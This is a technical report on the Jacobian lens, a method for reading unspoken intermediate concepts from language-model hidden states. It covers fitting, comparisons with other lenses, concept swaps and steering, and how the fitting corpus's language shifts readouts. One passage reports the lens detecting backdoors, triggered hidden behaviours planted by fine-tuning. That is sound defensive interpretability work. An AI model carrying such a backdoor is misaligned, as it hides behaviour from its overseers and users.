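For example, suppose hidden states have two entries, the vocabulary contains only "spider" and "ant", and W_U is the identity matrix. If J_ℓ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), these are the lens vectors of "spider" and "ant". A hidden state of (5, 7) then gives "spider" a score of 5 + 14 = 19 and "ant" a score of 10 + 7 = 17, so the lens ranks "spider" first.

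The older logit lens applies the output layer directly to h, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. In the example, it would give scores of 5 and 7 and rank "ant" first. This works well in late layers, where little computation remains, but it assumes that every layer represents words in the same coordinates as the last one.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) drops that assumption by training a linear map plus a constant for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the steps before it. On a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn.

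In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda suggests that a map trained to predict the output learns that thoughts of Mars tend to lead to "red", while a Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger the computation that gets from Mars to "red". The averaging probably matters too. Few reference prompts ask for a planet's colour, so whatever circuit does this computation should contribute little to the mean.

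Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used a mean Jacobian to fit a separate linear map for each relation, such as one that turns the representation of "Miles Davis" into "trumpet" for the relation "plays instrument". The Jacobian lens applies the same first-order approximation to the model's output in general.

### The fitting algorithm

A backward pass computes the slopes of one number with respect to all the activations that produced it. The Jacobian has one row for each entry of the final state, so it needs one backward pass per entry:

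1. Draw the reference prompts. The default is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data.
2. Run the model forwards on one prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
3. Pick entry i of the target-layer state and sum it over all positions.
4. Run a backward pass from that sum to get its slopes with respect to every stored hidden state.
5. At each layer, average the slopes over source positions. This gives row i of the prompt's matrix.
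6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every entry.
7. Average the matrices over prompts.

If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, fitting on the default corpus requires about 4.1 million backward passes, although researchers can batch them. Smaller corpora often suffice. Nanda reports that fitting a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 chips.

Someone who needs lens vectors for only a few words can avoid computing the whole matrix. If step 3 sums a word's score instead of one entry of the state, a single backward pass per prompt gives that word's lens vector. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of published lenses, uses this shortcut to track 32 random output directions across 24 stages of a model's training.

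Step 3 sums the effects on later positions, although the formula for J_ℓ describes an average. The documentation of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, confirms the sum. If all prompts have the same length, the sum differs from an equally weighted average over pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. Averaging over targets separately for each source position would also change the relative weights of the effects. Suppose a prompt has two positions, each with a slope of 4 on itself, and the first has a slope of 2 on the second. Summing over targets and then averaging over sources gives (6 + 4)/2 = 5, and the first position's effect on the second contributes 20% of that. Averaging over targets first gives (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, and the same effect contributes only 14%.

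Errors in such details are hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. One used the hidden state entering a transformer block instead of the state leaving it. This produced the neighbouring layer's matrix, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.96 with those of a published lens, so the difference could look like noise. The documentation also warns against pooling the positions of all prompts into one mean, which would give longer prompts more weight.

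Two fitted lenses are also hard to compare because the residual stream passes each hidden state straight through to later layers. This adds an identity matrix to every Jacobian, whatever the model has learned. In the Olmo measurements, vectors from a randomly initialised model had a cosine of 0.51 with those from the trained model. Subtracting the identity's contribution reduced the cosine to 0.008.

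### Choices other than the prompts

Gurnee and colleagues varied the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that most versions performed similarly.

| Choice | Options | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Last or second-to-last | The last layer sometimes added noise to the readout, so they used the second-to-last |
| Attention patterns | Let them respond to the change in h, or hold them fixed | Holding them fixed sometimes increased the effect of removing a word's direction |
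| Target positions | Present and future, present only, or future only | Present-only versions were only slightly better than the logit lens |
| Average over prompts | Mean or median of each entry | Results were similar, with a small advantage in readout for the mean with the second-to-last layer |
| First positions of a prompt | Include or skip | Skipping them made no meaningful difference |

The last layer may add noise because it specialises in adjusting the next-token prediction. Holding attention patterns fixed separates what information attention moves from where the model attends. Gurnee and colleagues also considered dropping positions whose hidden states have unusually large norms and prompts with unusually large Jacobians, since a few extreme values can dominate a mean.

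The result for target positions suggests why the lens improves on the logit lens. In Nanda's example, a model that has just processed "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" because it may be useful later, even though the word is unlikely to come next. A lens restricted to the present position is unlikely to find it. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the present-only version better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their scores may not capture this advantage, because they count a concept as found if it appears at any layer.

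Some of these choices matter more in other models. In a test on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, skipping the first 32 positions reduced the typical rank of the model's predicted token in the early layers from 8,320 to 408 (0 is best). The first tokens of a prompt often have extremely large activations, which may explain the difference.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the choice of target can determine whether the lens works. The study tested two looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. With the final state as the target, the lens failed as a readout on both. Changing the targets to ones that each hidden state could reach fixed the problem with the same 1,000 prompts and fitting code, so an unreadable lens does not necessarily mean that the corpus is wrong.

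A researcher can also fit several averages for each layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. This keeps opposite slopes in different contexts from cancelling in a single average, but the researcher must choose the weights.

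### Adding, removing and swapping words

The lens vectors can also change a hidden state h. Adding a word with lens vector v means computing h + αv, and removing it means subtracting the component of h along v, as in the directional ablation described earlier. In the spider example, adding the "ant" vector (2, 1) to (5, 7) gives (7, 8). This raises the score of "ant" by 5, but it also raises the score of "spider" by 4 because the two vectors overlap. Removing the "spider" direction lowers the score of "spider" from 19 to 0 and the score of "ant" from 17 to 1.8.

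A swap avoids much of this interference. It exchanges one concept for another in three steps:

1. Put the two lens vectors into a matrix V = [v_s v_t].
2. Find the coordinates c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse. These are the amounts of v_s and v_t that best reproduce h.
3. Exchange the two coordinates to get c′, and set h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The hidden state (5, 7) equals 3 × (1, 2) + 1 × (2, 1), so its coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Swapping these coordinates gives (7, 5), which scores 17 for "spider" and 19 for "ant". In a larger model, the swap doesn't change the part of h outside the plane of the two vectors.

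Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to test whether Claude reasons with the concepts the lens reads. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. After they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, it answered 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the matching answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

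The "ant" vector might simply contain some of the direction for "6", so a further experiment swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

Swaps were less reliable when the same pair of vectors had to work in several kinds of question. For example, replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Success was more likely when the original word's vector had a high cosine similarity with the hidden state, so a researcher can check this similarity before relying on a swap.

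Gurnee and colleagues also compared lens vectors with a more conventional concept vector, which was the hidden state after a request such as "Tell me about lightning" minus the mean over 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the variance. But when the model had to name an item it had thought of, swapping along the lens part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the original lens vectors, with all changes equal in magnitude. Naming a word is the task the lens is built for, and the gap was smaller on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. On those questions, with probes built from several prompts per concept, swapping along the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

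### Comparing the lenses

To compare readouts, Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts for which they knew an unspoken intermediate concept in advance. The sets covered multi-step factual questions, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme and spelling errors. They scored each readout on how often the concept appeared among its top k words, across a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on every set, with a modest lead over the logit lens on factual questions and associations and a substantial one on the other four. The tuned lens did worst, and found almost none of the concepts in the association and rhyme sets, where the next token was a full stop or a new line.

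On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding direction from either other lens. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions at all three model sizes. This comparison suggests that the logit and tuned lenses are weaker for interventions rather than useless, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls them largely useless.

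The ranking changes completely when the goal is to predict the next token. The tuned lens is best because it is trained to do this. The Jacobian lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a lens that always gave the final answer would hide the steps before it. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor test of a Jacobian lens.

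In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readouts. The Jacobian lens had its largest advantage over the logit lens between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, and all three gave similar readouts near the end.

All three also share a restriction to single tokens, so the Jacobian lens could show "blackmail" only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues' template lens avoids this by averaging activations instead of slopes. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a word without using it, and the lens computes

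t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the mean hidden state at the end of the passages for word w, μ is the mean across words, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Performance stayed roughly constant for words of up to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as words became longer. But because the template lens learns from correlations, it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

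### Does it work on other models?

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, replicated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts from the Pile, a large text collection, using the second-to-last layer as the target and skipping the first four positions. They also had to write new test questions to suit the model.

The translation and spelling results replicated for both reading and intervention. Swapping a word that the model was about to report had a weak but positive effect. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda attributes to either experimental error or the model's weaker abilities. The multi-step factual questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always had a larger effect than swapping the intermediate concept, so the result doesn't show that Qwen used the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects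 that the questions were too easy and that they paired words such as "France" and "Paris", whose directions are closely related.

Nanda still concludes that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens and takes little enough compute to be preferable in practice. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a small advantage. It looked for answers that the model Minerva-7B represented internally but didn't give. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the layers, the Jacobian lens found them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The Jacobian lens led by two or three prompts in each of the other three depth ranges.

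The Jacobian lens did much worse on GPT-2. For the token the model was about to predict, it gave a worse rank than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the smaller model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. This mostly agrees with the results on Claude, where the Jacobian lens was also worst at next-token prediction. But on GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which is harder to explain for a lens that averages over future positions. The test didn't cover finding unspoken intermediate concepts, so it doesn't contradict the main use of the lens on Claude. The logit lens is also a stronger baseline on GPT-2 than on models such as BLOOM and OPT, where it fails entirely.

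For steering, the results are much more consistent. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested word directions in 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted each lens on 256 passages from Wikipedia and tested 300 words on new passages. About halfway through each model, they scaled a word's vector to the typical length of a hidden state and added it to every position from the 17th onwards. In 18 of the 19 models, 92–100% of the words tested became the most likely of 1,500 candidates when their vectors were added. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, only 52% did at that depth, but 98.7% did when the vectors were added 73% of the way through the model.

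The sum over later positions helps explain this success. When a researcher adds the same small vector δ at every position, the effects of earlier positions accumulate at later ones. To first order, the total change in a word's score, averaged over the reference prompts, is proportional to v·δ, so for a fixed length of δ, v is the direction that raises the score most on average. It needn't be the best direction on any particular prompt. The same calculation predicts side effects on other words, as in the spider example. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the side effects Murphy and Brostow measured.

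These vectors come from the slopes of word scores, so it is less surprising that they raise those scores than that Claude changed its answer from 8 to 6. The added vectors were also as long as the hidden states, which is a large intervention. A model can respond strongly to a direction it rarely uses in its own reasoning, so promoting words with these vectors doesn't show whether the lens can read that reasoning.

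## Why the fitting corpus changes an averaged Jacobian, and by how much

A word's lens vector usually raises that word's score on prompts outside the fitting corpus, so part of what the Jacobian lens measures must hold across contexts. Other effects of a hidden state vary with the prompt, and averaging can preserve them, shrink them or reverse their sign, depending on which prompts the corpus contains.

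### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow and colleagues derive how much weight the lens gives to a direction. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the hidden state, and let K(c, τ) be the local Jacobian in context c for an output τ tokens later, where a context is one position in one text. The lens matrix J is the average of K over lags τ and contexts c. Jv is therefore the average effect of v on the final layer, and its length is the weight that v gets. This length is the product of three factors:

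‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

If G(c) is the average of K(c, τ) over lags, the factors are:

- **Magnitude**, a(v) = E‖K(c, τ)v‖, the average size of the effect, whatever its direction.
- **Lag coherence**, ρ_τ(v) = E‖G(c)v‖ / E‖K(c, τ)v‖, which measures how consistent the effect is from one later token to the next.
- **Context coherence**, ρ_c(v) = ‖E[G(c)v]‖ / E‖G(c)v‖, which measures how consistent the effect is from one context to another.

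The numerators and denominators cancel when multiplied, so the formula holds exactly for any model and corpus. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors can't be longer than the average of their lengths.

A direction with a large effect on every prompt can get less weight than one with a small effect. A direction with a magnitude of 10 and two coherences that multiply to 0.05 has a weight of 0.5, while one with a magnitude of 1 and coherences that multiply to 0.9 has a weight of 0.9. Ostrow and colleagues expect a document's topic to have high lag coherence, because it stays the same from word to word, and a word's grammatical type to have low lag coherence. Context coherence falls when earlier text in the prompt, such as "today is opposite day", changes what a feature implies.

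Cancellation can also give the average a structure that none of the individual Jacobians has. Suppose one Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 1, and another does the reverse. Their average multiplies both coordinates by 5, so it favours neither direction, even though each Jacobian strongly favours one. Ostrow and colleagues prove a version of this for larger matrices, in which every Jacobian has the same steeply falling singular values but the singular values of the average become equal.

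They also looked for such differences in four language models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 local Jacobians on 96 texts, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, recipes and contract clauses. In their plots, the largest singular values of the mean Jacobian differ from those of the individual Jacobians.

### A direction that reverses in 5% of contexts

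Suppose a direction raises a word's score by 1 in 95% of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other 5%. Its average effect is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9. The size of the effect is 1 everywhere, so the context coherence is also 0.9. The average is off by 0.1 in the common contexts. In the rare ones, it has the wrong sign and is off by 1.9, so they account for 95% of the mean squared error.

A larger corpus with the same proportions gives the same +0.9, so the error in the rare contexts is reference mismatch. Changing the proportions does change the average:

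| Share of contexts where the effect reverses | Average effect | Context coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | 1 |
| 5% | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Context coherence therefore depends on both the corpus and the direction. The second and last rows have the same coherence but averages of opposite sign. The first row has perfect coherence because its corpus contains none of the contexts where the effect reverses. A researcher who measures high coherence on ordinary web text still doesn't know how the direction behaves on prompts that are rare in such text, such as prompts about deception.

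Two directions can also have the same weight for different reasons. If the effect in the common contexts is +3 on the next token and −1 on the one after, and both signs are reversed in the rare contexts, then the magnitude is 2, the lag coherence is 0.5 and the context coherence is 0.9. The weight is again 0.9, even though each effect is at least as large as before. Ostrow and colleagues suggest searching for directions with low context coherence, which would identify information that the ordinary lens suppresses. Such a search could also show where the choice of corpus matters most.

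Effects can interfere without being opposites. Suppose a direction represents the capital of the United Kingdom, and raises "London" by 1 in English contexts and "伦敦", the Chinese word for London, by 1 in Chinese contexts. With the two words as coordinates, the effects are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A corpus that is 60% English gives an average of (0.6, 0.4), so the lens ranks "London" first. At 40% English, the average is (0.4, 0.6) and "伦敦" ranks first. The average changes gradually with the mixture, but the top word switches at 50%. If the corpus is in only one language, the context coherence is 1 and you can't tell from the lens that another language would give a different word.

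Ostrow and colleagues tested the role of context coherence on small two-layer transformers. They generated sequences from three hidden variables, each with two states, and trained the transformers to predict the next token. The tokens showed the first variable's state inverted half of the time, the second's 12.5% of the time and the third's never. A key in the preceding token indicated whether the state would be inverted. For an optimal predictor, the theory gives context coherences of 0, 0.75 and 1 for the three variables, and the variables ranked in the same order under the lenses.

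However, the coherences measured in the transformers were less spread out than predicted. The first variable's coherence was well above 0, and the other two were below their predicted values, so the theory predicted the order of the effects better than their size. The task was also easy, and the experimenters could adjust its variables separately, so the result doesn't show how context coherence is distributed among the directions of a large language model.

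### How the density of hidden states enters

Yan and colleagues show in another way that an average Jacobian depends on its corpus. Let f(h) be the output as a function of the hidden state, and let p(h) be the density of hidden states, which is high where they are common and low where they are rare. The score is the gradient of the log density,

s(h) = ∇ log p(h),

and is unrelated to the scores that a lens gives to words. The average Jacobian is then

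E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ].

When h is a single number, this follows from integration by parts. The average slope is ∫ f′(h)p(h)dh, which equals −∫ f(h)p′(h)dh if f(h)p(h) vanishes at both ends. Since p′(h) = p(h)s(h), this is −∫ f(h)s(h)p(h)dh, which involves only the values of f and the shape of the density, not the slope of f.

For a density with a single peak, the score is positive below the peak and negative above it, so the minus sign gives outputs above the peak positive weight and outputs below it negative weight. The average slope is therefore a weighted difference between outputs on the two sides of the peak. Using a corpus with its peak elsewhere changes which parts of the function are compared.

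The example f(h) = h² from the beginning of the report shows this. When h is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the score is −(h − 1), so the average slope is E[h²(h − 1)] = E[h³] − E[h²] = 4 − 2 = +2. When the mean is −1, the score is −(h + 1), and the average slope is E[h³] + E[h²] = −4 + 2 = −2. These values match the earlier ones but were obtained without differentiating f.

If the hidden states have a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). The identity then becomes

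E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h)Σ⁻¹,

which is W*, the slope of the least-squares linear fit. Yan and colleagues base their least-squares reading of the lens on this equality, and Ostrow and colleagues reject that reading because hidden states are far from Gaussian.

Yan and colleagues had already included a correction for this. They write the score as its Gaussian form plus a remainder r(h), which gives

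W* − E[J_f(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ].

The gap disappears if the remainder r(h) is zero or uncorrelated with the output. Otherwise, its size is at most the typical fluctuation of the output multiplied by the typical size of r(h). Extreme hidden states can make this limit very loose, so the correction describes the gap without showing that it is small. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the separate error from fitting a straight line to a curved function shrank towards the output layer. They suggest that these two errors explain why early layers give poor readouts.

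This dispute is about whether the lens is close to the best linear fit. The identity for the average Jacobian doesn't require Gaussian hidden states, so both sides can accept that the corpus's density affects the lens.

But the identity also treats the output as a function of h alone. In a transformer, the final layer also depends on the hidden states at other positions, so the slope at the same h can differ between prompts. The corpus therefore affects the average both through the hidden states it produces and through the text around them. In the London example, even if the hidden state were identical in every context, the language of the surrounding text would still change the average.

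### The same hidden states through lenses in three languages

The size of these changes in practice has to be measured. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this by changing only the language of the fitting corpus. They fitted each Jacobian lens on 100 texts in English, Chinese or German from C4, a large web corpus. They then applied the lenses to the same hidden states, taken from the last position of each evaluation prompt, and checked whether the lenses ranked the same token first.

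For Ministral-3-8B, they fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts. Differences between the two English lenses, or the two Chinese ones, show how much the result varies when only the sample changes. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens. Each comparison used 80 prompts, except English–German, which used 90 and excluded words with similar forms in the two languages.

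| Model and lenses | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
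| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |

The layers were 22, 26, 28 and 31 for Ministral, and 21, 24, 26 and 29 for Qwen. On Ministral, changing the language of the fitting corpus changed the top tokens on 64–100% of prompts, while changing the texts within a language changed them on 1–10%. Sampling error can't explain a difference this large. A researcher who refitted the lens on more English text and got the same top tokens would conclude that it was stable, even though a Chinese corpus would have given different ones on most prompts.

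The evidence for Qwen is less complete because He and colleagues fitted only one lens per language at each corpus size. Disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses was 51–80%, and tripling the number of texts hardly changed it, which suggests that the small sample wasn't the main cause. The English and German lenses also disagreed, so the effect doesn't require languages with different scripts, but near the output they agreed much more often than the English and Chinese lenses did.

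He and colleagues also fitted a linear map by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, and found that it too depends on the corpus. Versions fitted on English and Chinese text had different top tokens on 24–94% of prompts, depending on the layer. When both were fitted on the English corpus, the ridge map and the Jacobian lens had different top tokens on 49–92% of prompts. Changing the method can therefore affect the top token about as much as changing the corpus.

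These figures count every change in the top-ranked token, including swaps between two tokens with nearly equal scores. They cover only one position per prompt and four layers per model. They show that the top token is sensitive to the corpus, but they don't measure how much the meaning changes.

### Shared features beneath different words

One lens might show "London" and another "伦敦", which name the same city. To distinguish such cases from real disagreements, He and colleagues split each token's score into parts that several tokens can share.

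Each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix W_U. Sparse Readout Prism trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each row as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a shared dictionary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the state the lens passes to W_U, so the score splits into a contribution from each feature, an offset shared by all tokens, and a remainder the dictionary doesn't capture. The autoencoder learns the dictionary from W_U alone, so the dictionary doesn't depend on the fitting corpus.

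Suppose the row for "London" is the sum of a feature for the city and one for English words, and the row for "伦敦" is the sum of the same city feature and one for Chinese words. If the city, English and Chinese features contribute 10, 3 and 1 under the English lens, "London" scores 13 and "伦敦" scores 11. If they contribute 10, 1 and 3 under the Chinese lens, the two scores swap. The top word changes, but the city feature still contributes most to the winning score.

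He and colleagues found this pattern at layer 26 of Qwen, with a Chinese prompt that gives the capital of China and then asks for the capital of the United Kingdom. The English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked "伦敦" first, but both had the same dominant feature. Across all prompts at that layer, the lenses' top tokens differed on 51% of prompts, and their dominant features matched on 75%.

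Translation doesn't explain every difference between the English and Chinese lenses. When their top tokens differed, the lenses shared a dominant feature in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. At Qwen's layer 21, the top tokens differed on 80% of prompts and the dominant features matched on only 26%, so both differed on at least 54%.

The lenses might still agree on weaker features, so He and colleagues compared the full sets of contributions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.70 between the English and Chinese lenses on both models, and 0.98–0.99 between lenses in the same language on Ministral. It was below 0.10 between different concepts from the same kind of task, so features that appear in every readout can't explain the similarity across languages. The English and Chinese corpora gave related readings, but each feature's contribution changed with the corpus.

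These results depend on how well the dictionary represents the unembedding matrix. In a separate test on Ministral, the rows rebuilt from the dictionary gave the right sign and an error below 50% for 77.7% of score differences. Retraining the dictionary can also divide the same score among different features. The comparison between lenses is more reliable than the meaning of any single feature, because each model's lenses share one dictionary.

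### Does the model think in English?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports English words in the readouts of a Chinese prompt and interprets them as evidence that the intermediate computation occurs in English. He et al. show that the words alone can't establish this. For 39 of their 80 prompts on Qwen, the most common script across the four layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Both lenses were applied to the same hidden states, so if the script revealed the language of the computation, the model would have been computing in both languages at once. The split was less frequent with the larger corpora, and it didn't occur on control prompts where the expected token was a digit or a name that is the same in both languages.

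The lens is an average over the text it is fitted on, so a lens fitted on English text estimates which words a hidden state would promote in English contexts, where "London" is usually the right form. A lens fitted on Chinese text estimates the same thing for Chinese contexts. Both can be correct averages without showing which language, if any, the model uses internally.

These experiments also don't rule out that the model uses English. Stronger evidence that it does would be a readout that stayed English when the lens was fitted on Chinese text, or an intervention on something specific to English that changed the model's answer to a Chinese prompt. The logit lens has no fitting corpus, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but it has its own biases towards certain tokens.

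Someone who wants to detect a concept can accept words from several languages, so that the result depends less on which language the concept appears in. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a Jacobian lens to measure how often Qwen3-8B represented a statement as false. For each generated token, it counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens meant something like "false", "mistake" or "confuse". It used 15 English terms and 35 Chinese ones because the readouts contained both languages. A count based only on the English terms could have fallen simply because a different fitting corpus made the same concept appear in Chinese.

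### Why a recovery test can miss the change

The main paper on the lens seems to contradict these results. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the distribution of fitting texts and leaving some token positions out of the average, such as those followed by punctuation or other symbols without letters or digits. None of these changes meaningfully improved on the default.

They judged the lenses by the recovery test described earlier, which counts a known intermediate concept as found if it is among the top k tokens at any layer. Suppose the concept is "Mars", and one lens's top tokens are "Mars", "planet" and "red", while another's are "planet", "Mars" and "red". Their top words differ, but both lenses recover "Mars" for every k of 2 or more. Finding "Mars" a few layers later doesn't change the result either, because any layer counts. He and colleagues compared the top word at each layer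 separately, so both kinds of change affect their measure.

The lack of improvement also doesn't show that restricting the corpus had no effect, since a restricted corpus might help on some prompts and hurt on others, leaving the average score about the same. Gurnee and colleagues don't mention a switch to another language among their restrictions, so the two papers may have changed the corpus by very different amounts. If they had switched to Chinese, their test could have penalised the lens unfairly, because "火星", the Chinese word for Mars, wouldn't match an English answer key. He and colleagues didn't measure recovery. Applying both papers' measures to the same pairs of lenses would resolve much of this uncertainty.

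The choice of positions may also affect recovery. Yan and colleagues measured the energy of each pair of positions, defined as the squared size of the local Jacobian from one to the other. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total energy, so a few positions can dominate the average even when all positions have equal weight. When they averaged over only the 10–20% of positions with the highest energy, the lens recovered intermediate concepts considerably better. Gurnee and colleagues had instead considered excluding prompts with unusually large Jacobians as outliers. Whether a large Jacobian is informative or just noisy may depend on the model and on how the researcher selects positions.

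The clustered lens mentioned earlier, called the J++-lens, goes further. If a share pᵢ of positions belongs to cluster i, and Jᵢ is the average Jacobian in that cluster, the ordinary lens is

J = p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ + … + p₈J₈.

The J++-lens replaces the shares with weights chosen to recover intermediate concepts on practice questions. For example, the lens should show "heart" when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Positive weights that add up to 1 would be equivalent to changing the proportions of the same clusters in the reference distribution. No change of corpus could reproduce the effect of negative weights, because they subtract a cluster's average effect.

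*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used both lenses to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a fine-tuned model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. When applied to the weight differences between the original and fine-tuned models, the J++-lens ranked a word naming the behaviour higher than the ordinary lens did in 11 of 12 settings. This suggests that a corpus's default proportions aren't the best for every purpose. But the J++-lens also uses a modified backward pass that reduces noise, and it was fitted on 64 Wikipedia passages instead of 300, so the reweighting may not account for all of the improvement.

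*JLD* (2026), which uses a Jacobian lens to measure how different two images look, found that the lens hardly changed when it was fitted on half of the 100 images. The paper split the images into two halves and fitted a lens on each. On a scale where 1 means that two lenses select the same subspace, each half's lens overlapped the full lens by 0.935–0.963. Changing the output target from the final layer to the next block reduced the overlap to 0.510. Because the full set contains both halves and all the images came from one collection, the test measures sampling error, like the comparison between two English lenses. *JLD* recommends refitting the lens on representative images for a new domain.

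### Reusing a lens after further training

Researchers often fit a lens on one version of a model and apply it to later versions. Further training can change the hidden states, the slopes of the later layers, and the output head (the final normalisation and unembedding). The researcher has to decide which of these changes the readout should reflect.

| Lens matrix | Output head | What can change the readout between versions |
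|---|---|---|
| From the original model | From the original model | Hidden states |
| From the original model | From each version | Hidden states and output head |
| Refitted for each version | From each version | Hidden states, output head and slopes of the later layers |

The first option detects changes in the hidden states most cleanly. The last comes closest to showing what each version is likely to output, but it mixes all the changes together even when the fitting texts are the same.

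Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that the choice of output head can matter a great deal. Dalton followed Olmo-3-7B through three further stages of training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton used the same lens throughout, fitted on the base model with 616 generic texts.

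Dalton tested the lens on 30 steps where the model added a carried digit in a written addition problem. For each step, Dalton applied the lens to the layer 23 hidden state just before the digit appeared and recorded the rank of the correct token, where 1 is best.

| Stage | Median rank with the stage's own head | Median rank with the base head |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 |
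| After preference training | 33,643 | 2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 |

With their own heads, the later versions seemed to have almost no trace of the digit, but the base head ranked it near the top from the same hidden states. The problem disappeared just before the result of the addition, where the median ranks were 1, 1.5 and 2 with each stage's own head, and 1 with the base head. Checking only that position would have missed the mismatch. Dalton used the base head to compare versions so that changes in the head would not look like changes in the hidden states.

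The good ranks with the base head show that the old lens could still read those states at the chosen positions. Dalton didn't refit the lens, so the ranks don't show whether a refitted one would have read them better. The test also used 30 steps that strongly influenced the model's later reasoning. The correct token was the next one in the text, but the lens is mainly used to find concepts the model hasn't stated.

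Reusing a lens has worked in other settings. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fitted one lens on the original Qwen3-8B, using 24 generic texts of step-by-step reasoning, and used it to read every version of the model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the base model's J++-lens placed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, although neither its fitting corpus nor its practice questions involved backdoors. That method uses the lens to translate weight changes into words, so the result doesn't establish that an old lens gives accurate readings of a new model's hidden states on every kind of prompt.

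## Deciding how many reference prompts are enough

Refitting a lens for a new model version or language means repeating the computation over the reference prompts. He et al. spent about 11 GPU-hours fitting one Jacobian lens on 100 prompts for Qwen3.5-9B, and estimate that 1,000 prompts would take about 110. Steering vectors need much less computation, but someone has to write the contrasting prompts. In either case, it helps to know how much extra prompts improve accuracy.

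### The square-root law

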